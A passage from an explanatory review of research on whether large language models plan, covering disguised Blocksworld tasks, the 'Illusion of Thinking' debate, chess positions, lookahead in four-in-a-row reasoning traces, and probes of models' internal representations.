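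*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared models with planning programs on much harder problems. It used 360 newly generated tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The disguised version replaced every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and the planning programs had 30 minutes per task. A later version of the paper added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

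| Model or planning program | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (program) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (program) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planning program on the plain tasks and came within three tasks of it on the disguised ones. But it used far more computing power, and it wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random.

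The model's success on the disguised tasks doesn't seem to depend on recognising the originals. Its reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure alone, including Blocksworld, and never recognised the other four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have lowered its score much more on the kinds it didn't recognise. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the recognised kinds and from 141 to 134 on the rest.

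### Solving without comparing options

A valid plan doesn't prove that the model compared alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This routine solves any Blocksworld problem, including the three-block example, without comparing different orders of moves. The model still has to keep track of every block, which is hard over hundreds of actions, but it doesn't need to plan in the full sense.

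Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu also came from tasks that repeat the same sequences of actions. It solved 89 of the 90 plain tasks in two such domains, Childsnack and Spanner, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, it trailed by 156 to 181. Sokoban is a better test of planning because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 plain Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

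In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter test of whether models find the shortest plan. Their main Blocksworld problems hid each block needed for the goal in a separate tower. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans with more than 100 such blocks, whereas LAMA failed or produced increasingly long plans from about 25. Gemini also found the shortest plans when they recast the problem as abstract operations on a graph, although it began to fail earlier.

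This is good evidence against retrieval of stored plans, because no training text contains these particular ones. It is weaker evidence of search, because when the needed blocks are in separate towers, a player can always get the shortest plan by uncovering each one in turn and moving it straight to its place. When Bohnet and colleagues put two needed blocks in each tower, this method no longer guaranteed the shortest plan. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of the problems, but its plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that it switched to a less efficient routine.

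Their figures for the original problems are also hard to reconcile. They write that the model's successful plans were always the shortest possible, but they also report that it solved about 58% of the problems and only 21% in the fewest actions.

### Names chosen to mislead

How much disguised wording lowers a model's success depends on the replacement words. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, 300 four-block puzzles. It solved 96% in plain wording and 35% in the original disguise. Across 15 sets of replacement names, its success ranged from 5% to 47%. Its scores were among the lowest when the names formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting. It did better with largely unrelated words.

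Given a puzzle disguised with random strings, QwQ-32B unexpectedly identified it as Blocksworld and translated the strings back, using about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained a version of this disguise, so using random names does not guarantee that a problem is unfamiliar.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 89% in plain wording to 56% with random English words and 33% with the invented names. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 92% to 44% and 40% under the same two changes. On an even simpler task, fetching a key and unlocking a door, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 83% to 14%.

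Yet DeepSeek-R1 could work out what most of the invented names meant when Obadinma and Zhu asked it to translate them, and it usually planned well when given its own translation. It didn't use these meanings unless prompted, much as GPT-4 predicted its partner's choices but didn't act on the predictions. Feedback also helped. With up to three attempts and a checker's report on its errors, DeepSeek-R1 solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems with invented names.

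Models without extended reasoning also do gradually worse as more words change. Debnath and colleagues replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems a quarter at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, solved 27 of the original problems, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. The last three scores are too close to rank with so few problems, but the overall drop must come from the names because nothing else changed.

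All the planners that Obadinma and Zhu tested date from 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse with random strings, which suggests that newer models depend less on wording, but random strings are an easier test than names trained to cause failure.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made problems longer instead of changing their wording. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles, two of which caused most of the argument that followed.

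In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The shortest solution for three pairs takes 11 moves.

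The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles but solved almost none beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this decline began at seven or eight disks. Claude solved the five-disk version almost perfectly but failed the river crossing puzzle with three pairs, making only about four valid moves before its first error. Near the size at which they stopped finding solutions, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

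Critics objected that the test penalized models for the length of the answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a short program to print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The solution has 32,767 moves, so writing it out at even three tokens per move would exceed the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed.

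In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks but defended the main result. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40, long before a model could reach its output limit, so they are right that the limit can't explain these errors. The program is weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that a model could have memorised.

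*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-person boat for six or more pairs, who need a boat that holds four. They removed these cases, but the failures on the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved, remain.

Critics also object that a longer Tower of Hanoi puzzle requires more bookkeeping but no more choices, because a fixed rule determines every move. One of Shojaee and colleagues' own experiments supports this. When they put the algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point as without it. The models had nothing left to plan, so they must have failed at carrying out the steps. A planner does need this skill to predict where a long sequence of moves leads, but failure on longer puzzles is poor evidence about whether a model compares its options.

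The river crossing with three pairs is more informative because its solution is short and the player has to choose who crosses and who comes back. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of larger river crossings in training, which would fit heuristic response matching.

Later models handled much longer plans. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, frontier models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729. The collapse in 2025 therefore showed a limit of those models on those puzzles, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit on how many steps a language model can follow.

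### Strange chess positions and changing rules

A disguise keeps the problem and changes the words. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did the reverse. They kept the rules and notation of chess and changed how familiar the positions were. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds: common ones from master games, ones reached by ten random moves per side, and ones with pieces placed on the board at random. Each model had to give the best move. These are the shares of moves that broke the rules:

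| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

A knight moves the same way in every position, so a player who applied the rules each time should have had much less trouble. The quality of play fell too. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning played common positions well, but its legal moves in the random placements were no better than random legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models have learned patterns tied to familiar positions but lack a dependable representation of the game.

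These models were at their lowest reasoning settings, which left them little room to plan in writing. Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. They measured how much each move worsened the player's position in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in common positions, 85% after random moves and 65% in random placements. GPT-5 still lost an average of 12 per move in common positions and 299, about the value of a knight, in random placements.

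Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning mostly amplifies memory, partly because the gain per token was much lower in unfamiliar positions. But people also think longer about unfamiliar positions. The figures don't support the inference very well, because the largest proportional gain came in positions missing from the database of master games.

The random placements may also be harder. For example, the player may start in check, which makes most moves illegal. No people played these positions for comparison. The study counted malformed answers, about 14% of Claude's, as illegal moves. Still, difficulty and formatting are unlikely to explain Gemini's increase from 0.2% to 52%.

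In Baba Is You, unlike in chess, the player can change the rules during a game by pushing words around the board. Lining up FLAG, IS and WIN lets the player win by touching the flag, and pushing one of the words away cancels the rule. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) tested six models, none of them trained for long reasoning, by giving them text maps of 14 levels and asking for a solution to each level.

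GPT-4o did best. It usually described the level correctly and often proposed a reasonable solution, but the moves it listed frequently didn't match that solution. In two levels it misjudged the space around the words and so proposed breaking rules that the player couldn't break. The smaller models often misread the map.

One working solution from Gemini 1.5 Flash was more inventive. It proposed breaking the rule BABA IS MELT, making LAVA IS MELT so that the lava disappeared, and then forming BABA IS WIN, which ends the level because the player controls Baba. The model must have combined the effects of several rule changes or drawn on a similar solution in its training text, and one case isn't enough to tell which. The models couldn't try moves and see the results, so the test also provides little evidence about whether they could have adapted during play.

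### Does a model retrieve its plans?

Kambhampati's argument that language models do approximate retrieval explains the older results well. GPT-4 solved 210 plain problems and only one in disguise, even though both prompts stated all the rules, so its success must have depended mostly on familiar wording. The argument also fits o1-preview's plans for impossible goals, the illegal moves in strange chess positions, and the benefit of an outside checker, which Kambhampati's group recommends because it can catch a plan that merely looks right.

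A stronger form of the argument, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, was that a system that generates text one token at a time can't support the systematic search and backtracking that planning requires. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are hard to reconcile with this. The model also generates text one token at a time, but it can backtrack in its reasoning.

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and their co-authors changed their own description early. In their 2024 tests, they called older models approximate retrievers but o1 an approximate reasoner. The change was a sensible response to the evidence, and it limits the original claim to models without extended reasoning, which no longer lead the field.

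Reasoning models could be retrieving procedures instead of finished plans. One such procedure is to put all the blocks on the table before building, which a model could have read many times. This would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where actions repeat. But to carry out a procedure on hundreds of new blocks, the model has to predict what each action changes, which pure retrieval was not supposed to require.

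The results with misleading names support the narrower claim that familiar words help a model use what it knows. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes failed even when it could translate the unfamiliar words. Newer models depend less on familiar wording. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks without it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer.

Researchers can test the claim about procedures, like any matching hypothesis, only if its defenders say in advance which problems have no ready-made procedure. Sokoban is a reasonable candidate. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 of 45 new Sokoban puzzles in which every name was replaced by a random string.

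## Whether written lookahead decides the move

A model that solves a disguised Sokoban puzzle has probably worked out some consequences of its moves in its reasoning trace. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) describes such traces as search trees written out in a line, and notes that the model can draw on all of its earlier search when it continues. But the model can also ignore that search. In a bandit task, Gemma 2 27B often calculated which button to press and then pressed another. A model could likewise describe the opponent's winning reply to a move and still make that move.

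Researchers can test whether the move depends on the lookahead by checking which parts of the trace predict the move, or by editing the trace and seeing whether the move changes.

### Minimax

The standard way to use lookahead in a two-player game is minimax. The player scores the position at the end of each line of moves it has considered, then works backwards to the current position. At each earlier position, it takes the highest score if the turn is its own and the lowest if the turn is the opponent's, because it assumes the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the player.

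Suppose a player is choosing between moves A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. Higher scores are better for the player.

| First move | Score right after the move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 | 6 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A myopic player, which judges only the position right after its own move, chooses A because 5 is more than 3. A minimax player chooses B because the opponent would answer A with reply 1. Either player could write down all six scores before moving, so their traces might look the same, and only the choice would distinguish them.

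### Search trees from four-in-a-row

Chen and colleagues looked for this difference in four-in-a-row, a two-player game on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is much rarer online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorised good moves.

In a tournament among 27 models, every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. The companies behind 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, release only summaries of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, among them DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of reasoning effort. These produced 9,696 readable reasoning traces.

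GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree by listing every first move the model considered, every reply it predicted, and so on. On 140 traces that a person also transcribed, GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's 98.6% of the time and matched it exactly 75% of the time. Most mismatches were small, typically a single move, so errors in reading the traces are unlikely to explain the main results.

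The trees were shallow. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 moves, counting each player's moves separately, so a typical model often didn't get as far as the opponent's reply. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. In the hand-checked traces, about 70% of the moves considered were first moves.

Models with larger trees won more often. When Chen and colleagues separated breadth (the number of first moves considered) from depth, breadth predicted winning and depth did not. This comparison has only 14 data points, and the models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from depth. GPT-OSS-120B gives a cleaner comparison, because the same network built larger trees and won more at high effort than at medium effort. But the extra reasoning may have helped in other ways, such as by helping the model read the board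 more carefully.

### Which rule predicts the moves

To find out how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from a tree. Each rule uses the same scoring function, h(s), which rates a position s without lookahead. It counts pieces near the centre and unblocked groups of two, three and four, then subtracts the opponent's from the player's. The researchers fitted the weight of each pattern separately to each model's moves.

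The full-tree rule is minimax over everything in the trace:

V(s) = h(s), if the written lookahead stops at s

V(s) = the highest V(s′), if the model is to move at s

V(s) = the lowest V(s′), if the opponent is to move at s

Here s′ stands for the positions that the trace considers after s. The myopic rule ignores them and scores only the position right after each first move:

V(s) = h(s)

The discount rule mixes the two:

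V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (the highest or lowest V(s′), as above)

The number γ is the weight on lookahead. The rule is myopic at γ = 0 and full minimax at γ = 1. In the example, A is worth 5 − 9γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so the player switches from A to B when γ exceeds 0.25.

Models don't always choose the highest-scoring move, so each rule gives a probability instead:

P(move i) = exp(V(sᵢ)) / Σ exp(V(sⱼ))

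The sum is over all first moves in the tree. With the scores above, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, while the full-tree rule gives B a probability of more than 99%.

One model produced too few usable trees. For all 13 remaining models, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule did. The myopic rule alone picked the right move on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree rule alone. When Chen and colleagues fitted the discount rule, γ was close to zero for every model.

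The trees still carried information. A fourth rule, which scored every legal move and ignored the trace, did worse than the myopic rule, especially for models that considered only a few moves. For those models, the selection of moves to consider largely determined the final choice.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether their choice of patterns had favoured the myopic rule. They replaced the patterns with a more general set that counts every mixture of the two players' pieces in a line of four squares. The myopic rule still fit all 13 models best, but γ was no longer always zero. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. A player with a γ of 0.44 would choose B in the example, so the claim that models ignore deeper lookahead entirely is a little too strong.

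The comparison may also understate the role of lookahead, because the scoring function reflects some of what will happen next without searching. If the opponent has three in an unblocked line after the model's move, h(s) counts this as a threat, which is much the same information as a prediction that the opponent will win on the next move. If a model rejected a move because it had predicted that reply, it would still look myopic here. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games.

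The full-tree rule may also be at a disadvantage because the lines in a trace have different lengths. Suppose a model examines move A as far as the opponent's reply and mentions move B only in passing. The rule then compares a position the opponent has just improved for itself with one where the opponent hasn't yet replied. If models look furthest into the moves they like best, the rule will tend to underrate the moves they go on to choose. Chen and colleagues showed, with simulated choices, that their method can usually tell a myopic player from a minimax player, but the models may be neither. For example, they could use lookahead only to rule out moves that lose at once, and choose among the rest without it.

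### Deleting parts of the trace

A rule can predict a move without describing what caused it, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the first move it discussed and how far ahead its reasoning went. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave each model its edited trace as if it were the model's own reasoning, and asked for a move with almost no room for further thought.

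Deleting only the final decision ("I'll play here") changed the move on 0.0% to 2.1% of turns. The table shows the results of also deleting all the text about one first move, and of then restoring some of it. Each cell gives one figure for each of the three models.

| Edit | Move changed, text about the chosen move | Move changed, text about the most discussed rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all of it | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
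| Put back paragraphs that mention only the first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also put back paragraphs that mention only the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The top row shows that the written reasoning affects the move, since a model that had chosen its move before writing would have repeated it anyway. But the models did repeat the move on 40% to 68% of turns, so the board, or the description of threats that usually opens a trace, must often have been enough for them to find it again.

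The other two rows show that a model hardly needs the deeper text when it gives its answer. Restoring only the paragraphs about the first move almost always restored the original move. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest assessment of each move drives the choice.

This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the edits came after the model had finished reasoning. A sentence like "playing here looks strong" counts as shallow text because it mentions only the first move, but the model may have written it because of three moves of lookahead in the previous paragraph. If so, deleting the lookahead afterwards still leaves its result in the text.

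Researchers could run a better test by intervening earlier. They could stop the trace just after the model predicts a harmless reply, replace that reply with one that wins for the opponent, and let the model continue. If it still recommended the same move, the written lookahead would have had no effect on its choice.

Chen and colleagues are probably right that these models made little use of lookahead beyond the opponent's next move, because the fitted rules and the deletions both support this and have different weaknesses. The evidence is weaker on whether the models used the opponent's next move itself.

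### How far the result extends

The study covers one game and models from 2025 or earlier, and its analysis leaves out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-6 Astra's written notes in ARC-AGI-3 look much more like working plans, but nobody has run a deletion test on them.

A second game, tic-tac-toe, gives only weak support. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) to write out their reasoning and then choose a move. After training, the models found a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up, up from at most 8%. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so a minimax player that broke ties consistently would rotate or reflect its move to match. The models did this only about 57% of the time, but many positions have several equally good moves, so a mismatch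 isn't necessarily a mistake.

Ignoring distant predictions might also be sensible, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A model that predicts the board correctly after 90% of single moves will have the right board after four moves only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In strange chess positions, sometimes half or more of the models' moves were illegal, so the models plainly weren't tracking the board reliably. Such a model might play worse if it relied on its own lookahead.

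Chen and colleagues offer two further explanations. It may be hard for a network to carry values back through a tree whose parts are scattered across thousands of words. Models may also write unused lookahead because nothing discourages it, whereas people find thinking tiring and stop when it no longer helps.

### How far ahead people look

Chen and colleagues contrast the models' average depth of 1.78 moves with a depth of 4 to 6 for people. The human figure comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which studied the same game on the same board. The researchers couldn't observe people's thoughts directly, so they built a program that searches for a move, makes human-like oversights and prunes unpromising lines. They adjusted it to predict each person's moves as well as possible, then defined that person's depth as the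 length of the best line in the adjusted program's search tree.

The program predicted about 41% of moves by 40 players, far more than chance. It also predicted, less precisely, how long they took and where they looked, which is good evidence that people search. But van Opheusden and colleagues caution against taking its estimates of search depth literally. Players report looking less far ahead, and the program's later moves are only loosely planned. The program also stops searching at random points, often long after its decision has settled. When the researchers gave it a more sensible stopping rule, its estimates of depth fell.

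The two numbers therefore measure different things, since one counts the moves a model wrote down and the other is the depth of search that best explains a person's choices. A model might look further ahead than it writes if it can plan inside a single pass through the network. It is fairer to compare how well different rules fit the moves that people and models chose. Tree search fitted people's choices better than myopic scoring did, and the reverse was true for the models.

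Chen and colleagues also say that human expertise in this game depends mainly on deeper search, which is an overstatement. Players' ratings rose by about 90 points over five practice sessions, and van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

People who are new to a game don't search deeply either. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people each play one round of tic-tac-toe and one round of each of five unfamiliar variants. The variants came from a set of 40, which differed in the board, the winning line or the number of pieces a player could place. They then compared three programs on the players' 9,892 moves. One program chose moves at random, and another searched about five moves ahead, like the model of expert play. The third looked only one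 move ahead and scored each move by how far it advanced the player's own line or blocked the opponent's.

Of the three programs, the one-move program predicted people's choices best overall and in 37 of the 41 games. It needed about 500 times fewer board evaluations than the deeper one. Towards the end of a game, deeper programs predicted people's choices about as well.

These results suggest that "myopic" should mean shallow planning. A player that pictures the board after each of several possible moves and picks the best one is planning, though only one move deep. Collins and colleagues regard this as a good use of limited effort by someone new to the game. Four-in-a-row was probably less familiar to the models than chess, so perhaps they played it as a beginner would. Unlike a beginner, though, the models also wrote out further moves, which seem to have had little effect on the move they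 chose.

### Letting a program do the search

In some systems lookahead clearly decides the move, because a separate program searches and then makes the move. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five games played at random, and asked it to write a Python simulator that lists the legal moves, works out the next position and detects when the game is over. They checked the code with tests built from the records, and Gemini received the error messages and tried again until the code passed or its budget ran out.

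The simulator is a world model in the sense used here, and Gemini wrote it from its prompt without any change to its weights. During play, a search program used the simulator to try 1,000 continuations before each move. In games with hidden cards, Gemini also wrote code to guess what the player couldn't see.

This system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games, four of which Lehrach and colleagues had invented. It beat Gemini in all five games without hidden information. They also ran the same search with the game's true code, and in those five games neither version was clearly better.

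That comparison shows that Gemini understood the rules well enough to write them down correctly, and that its code was as useful as the real simulator. But Gemini did nothing once the game began. The search program did all the lookahead, and it would have played just as well with a simulator written by a person. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can build a world model from a prompt, but it gives no evidence that a language model can plan with one.

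Some of the advantage came from forfeits rather than lookahead. A player that failed to give a legal move forfeited the game. Gemini did this so often in gin rummy that it lost to a system whose simulator, after 500 rounds of correction, still got between a fifth and a quarter of test transitions wrong.

*Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026), a talk by one of Lehrach's co-authors, shows how much legality alone can matter. Illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition. Murphy describes a harness that checks whether each proposed move is legal and has the model propose another if it isn't, without predicting what the move would lead to. With this harness, Flash came out ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games, and ahead of Flash without the harness in 12. When a system adds both a legality check and a search,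 researchers need to test the two separately to know what the search contributed.

A model can also write the rules in ordinary language and do the looking ahead itself. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes such an agent, built from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested on grid puzzles without being told the rules. The agent wrote down its guesses at the rules and revised them with experience. Before each move, it predicted the result of every available action and chose the action with the best predicted result. It reached a 54% success rate in Minesweeper, but hardly improved without its written rules.

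The written rules clearly helped, but removing them doesn't isolate the effect of lookahead, because rules can also guide a player that never predicts anything. The agent's weights also changed during training, so its progress combines in-context adaptation with learning from weight updates.

### Training a model to search

Chen and colleagues' finding could mean that networks of this kind can't use a written search tree, or only that nobody trained these networks to. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network, built like a language model, on text records of chess and three other board games. Given a position, it writes the legal moves and a score for each. It can also write the position that follows a move, so it serves as its own world model.

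They first added an outside search program, as Lehrach and colleagues did, but with the network in place of a simulator. Without search, the network's estimated chess rating was 2923. It rose to 2988 with 100 simulated continuations per move and 3209 with 2,000. The network was the same throughout, so the search must account for the gain. (The exact ratings are rough, because the slower versions couldn't have played at the speed on which the scale is based.)

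They then trained the network to work without the outside program, using minimax trees written out as text, with scores from a chess engine and the results carried back to the first move. The trained network writes such a tree in a single response, with the depth and breadth set in the prompt. On a sample of 5,980 positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

In one position the network first scored a move to d6 highest. It then looked one move further along its three best lines and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. More generally, it played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree. Asking for more lookahead is a kind of intervention too, although it also gave the network more computation.

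A strong move with a convincing explanation is weaker evidence that written lookahead decided the move. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. They had the language model analyse the positions after its most promising moves, combined those analyses into better explanations, and trained it on the results. After seven rounds, the model's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

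Search improved this model during training, but during play the chess network may already supply the right move. In the shortened example that Bhaskar and colleagues print, the explanation gives the best move before it describes the opponent's reply, so that description can't have caused the choice.

The network that Schultz and colleagues trained addresses one of Chen and colleagues' suggestions by showing that a network that generates text one token at a time can write a small search tree, carry the scores back and act on the result. But it learned to do so from millions of positions scored by game engines, and it can't hold a conversation. General reasoning models are mostly rewarded for correct final answers, which doesn't specifically train them to use every line they write. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding models directly for acting on deep lookahead, and their deletion test would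 be one way to check whether this worked.

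## What the network represents while it adapts

A reasoning trace contains only what a model writes down. Models that write no trace can also improve at a task as their prompts grow, so some of the adaptation must happen inside the network. Researchers study this internal adaptation with probes and interventions.

### Reading a network and altering it

Each layer of a language model gives every token a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that later layers use. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each list has 8,192 numbers. A hidden state depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself, so "apple" can have different hidden states at different points in a prompt.

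For example, a researcher would build a probe for the position of a chess piece by collecting hidden states from many games and training a simple classifier to predict the piece's true position from them. If the classifier is accurate on new games, the hidden states contain information about the piece's position.

A network may represent information without using it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read many of the coming numbers from the model's hidden states, but writing them takes no planning. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if it doesn't affect the response, and deployable if it does. In the example of the two doors, the model's hidden states might record that room 1 is empty while the model keeps choosing door A.

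Researchers can distinguish these cases by erasing, strengthening or replacing the information and checking whether the output changes as expected. Almost any damage to a network can change its output, so the test needs a control, such as erasing something unrelated of the same size. A negative result is hard to interpret because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Companies rarely give outsiders access to the hidden states of their closed models, so nearly all of these experiments use open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments can show that such a model forms a representation from its prompt and uses it, but frontier systems such as GPT-6 Astra may work differently.

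### A map from a random walk

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. They then took a random walk between neighbouring squares and wrote down the word on each. The prompt contained only this list, with no mention of a grid. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the current word counted as correct.

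To see what the network had learned, Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. When the walk was long enough, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words next to each other.

They measured this with the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state of word i, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² is the squared distance between their hidden states. The sum is over all pairs of words. Low energy means that neighbours have similar hidden states.

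Suppose there are only three words in a line, apple–sand–math, and each hidden state is a single number. Counting each pair once gives:

| Hidden states of apple, sand and math | Energy | Same sum over all three pairs | Energy as a share of that sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 1 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 26 | 0.96 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 24 | 0.33 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The second row reflects the line well. The third has the lowest energy but contains no information about the line, because all the words have the same hidden state. Lepori and colleagues therefore use the share in the last column. Park and colleagues repeated their measurements with standardised hidden states, which also rules out this case, and got similar but noisier results.

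As the walk got longer, the energy fell, reaching its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. The grid thus seems to form before the model predicts well, but that doesn't prove the model uses the grid.

A small intervention provides better evidence. In 1,000 prompts, Park and colleagues shifted the last word's hidden state along the two plotted directions to another word's position. If the network uses these positions, it should then predict a neighbour of the new position. It did so 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift, and 68% of the time when the shift used three directions. They call the test preliminary and conclude that these directions explain only part of the prediction.

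A new layout formed even when the words already had a familiar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week around a ring in shuffled order. The usual weekly circle remained in the first two principal components of the model's representations, and the new ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model still followed the new order.

The grid could have a fairly simple origin. Neighbouring words on the grid also appear next to each other in the text. A network that mixed a little of each preceding word into the current word's hidden state would therefore make neighbours' hidden states more similar without computing any layout.

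Park and colleagues considered another shortcut, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies a word next to it. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the chance that the current word has already appeared would be 64% after 50 words of context and 87% after 100. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster, so simple copying doesn't fit the results. But a list of which words follow which would still be enough for this task. A map becomes useful when a question requires combining several of those links.

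### Encoded but unused

Lepori and colleagues asked such questions. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. They confirmed that the models' hidden states came to reflect the layouts.

The first test delayed the answer. In one version, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models reliably named a valid next word in the first version but struggled in the second. The hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both, so a poorer representation of it can't explain the difference. Longer walks didn't help. The delay may not be the only cause, because answering a user's request is also a different task from continuing a list.

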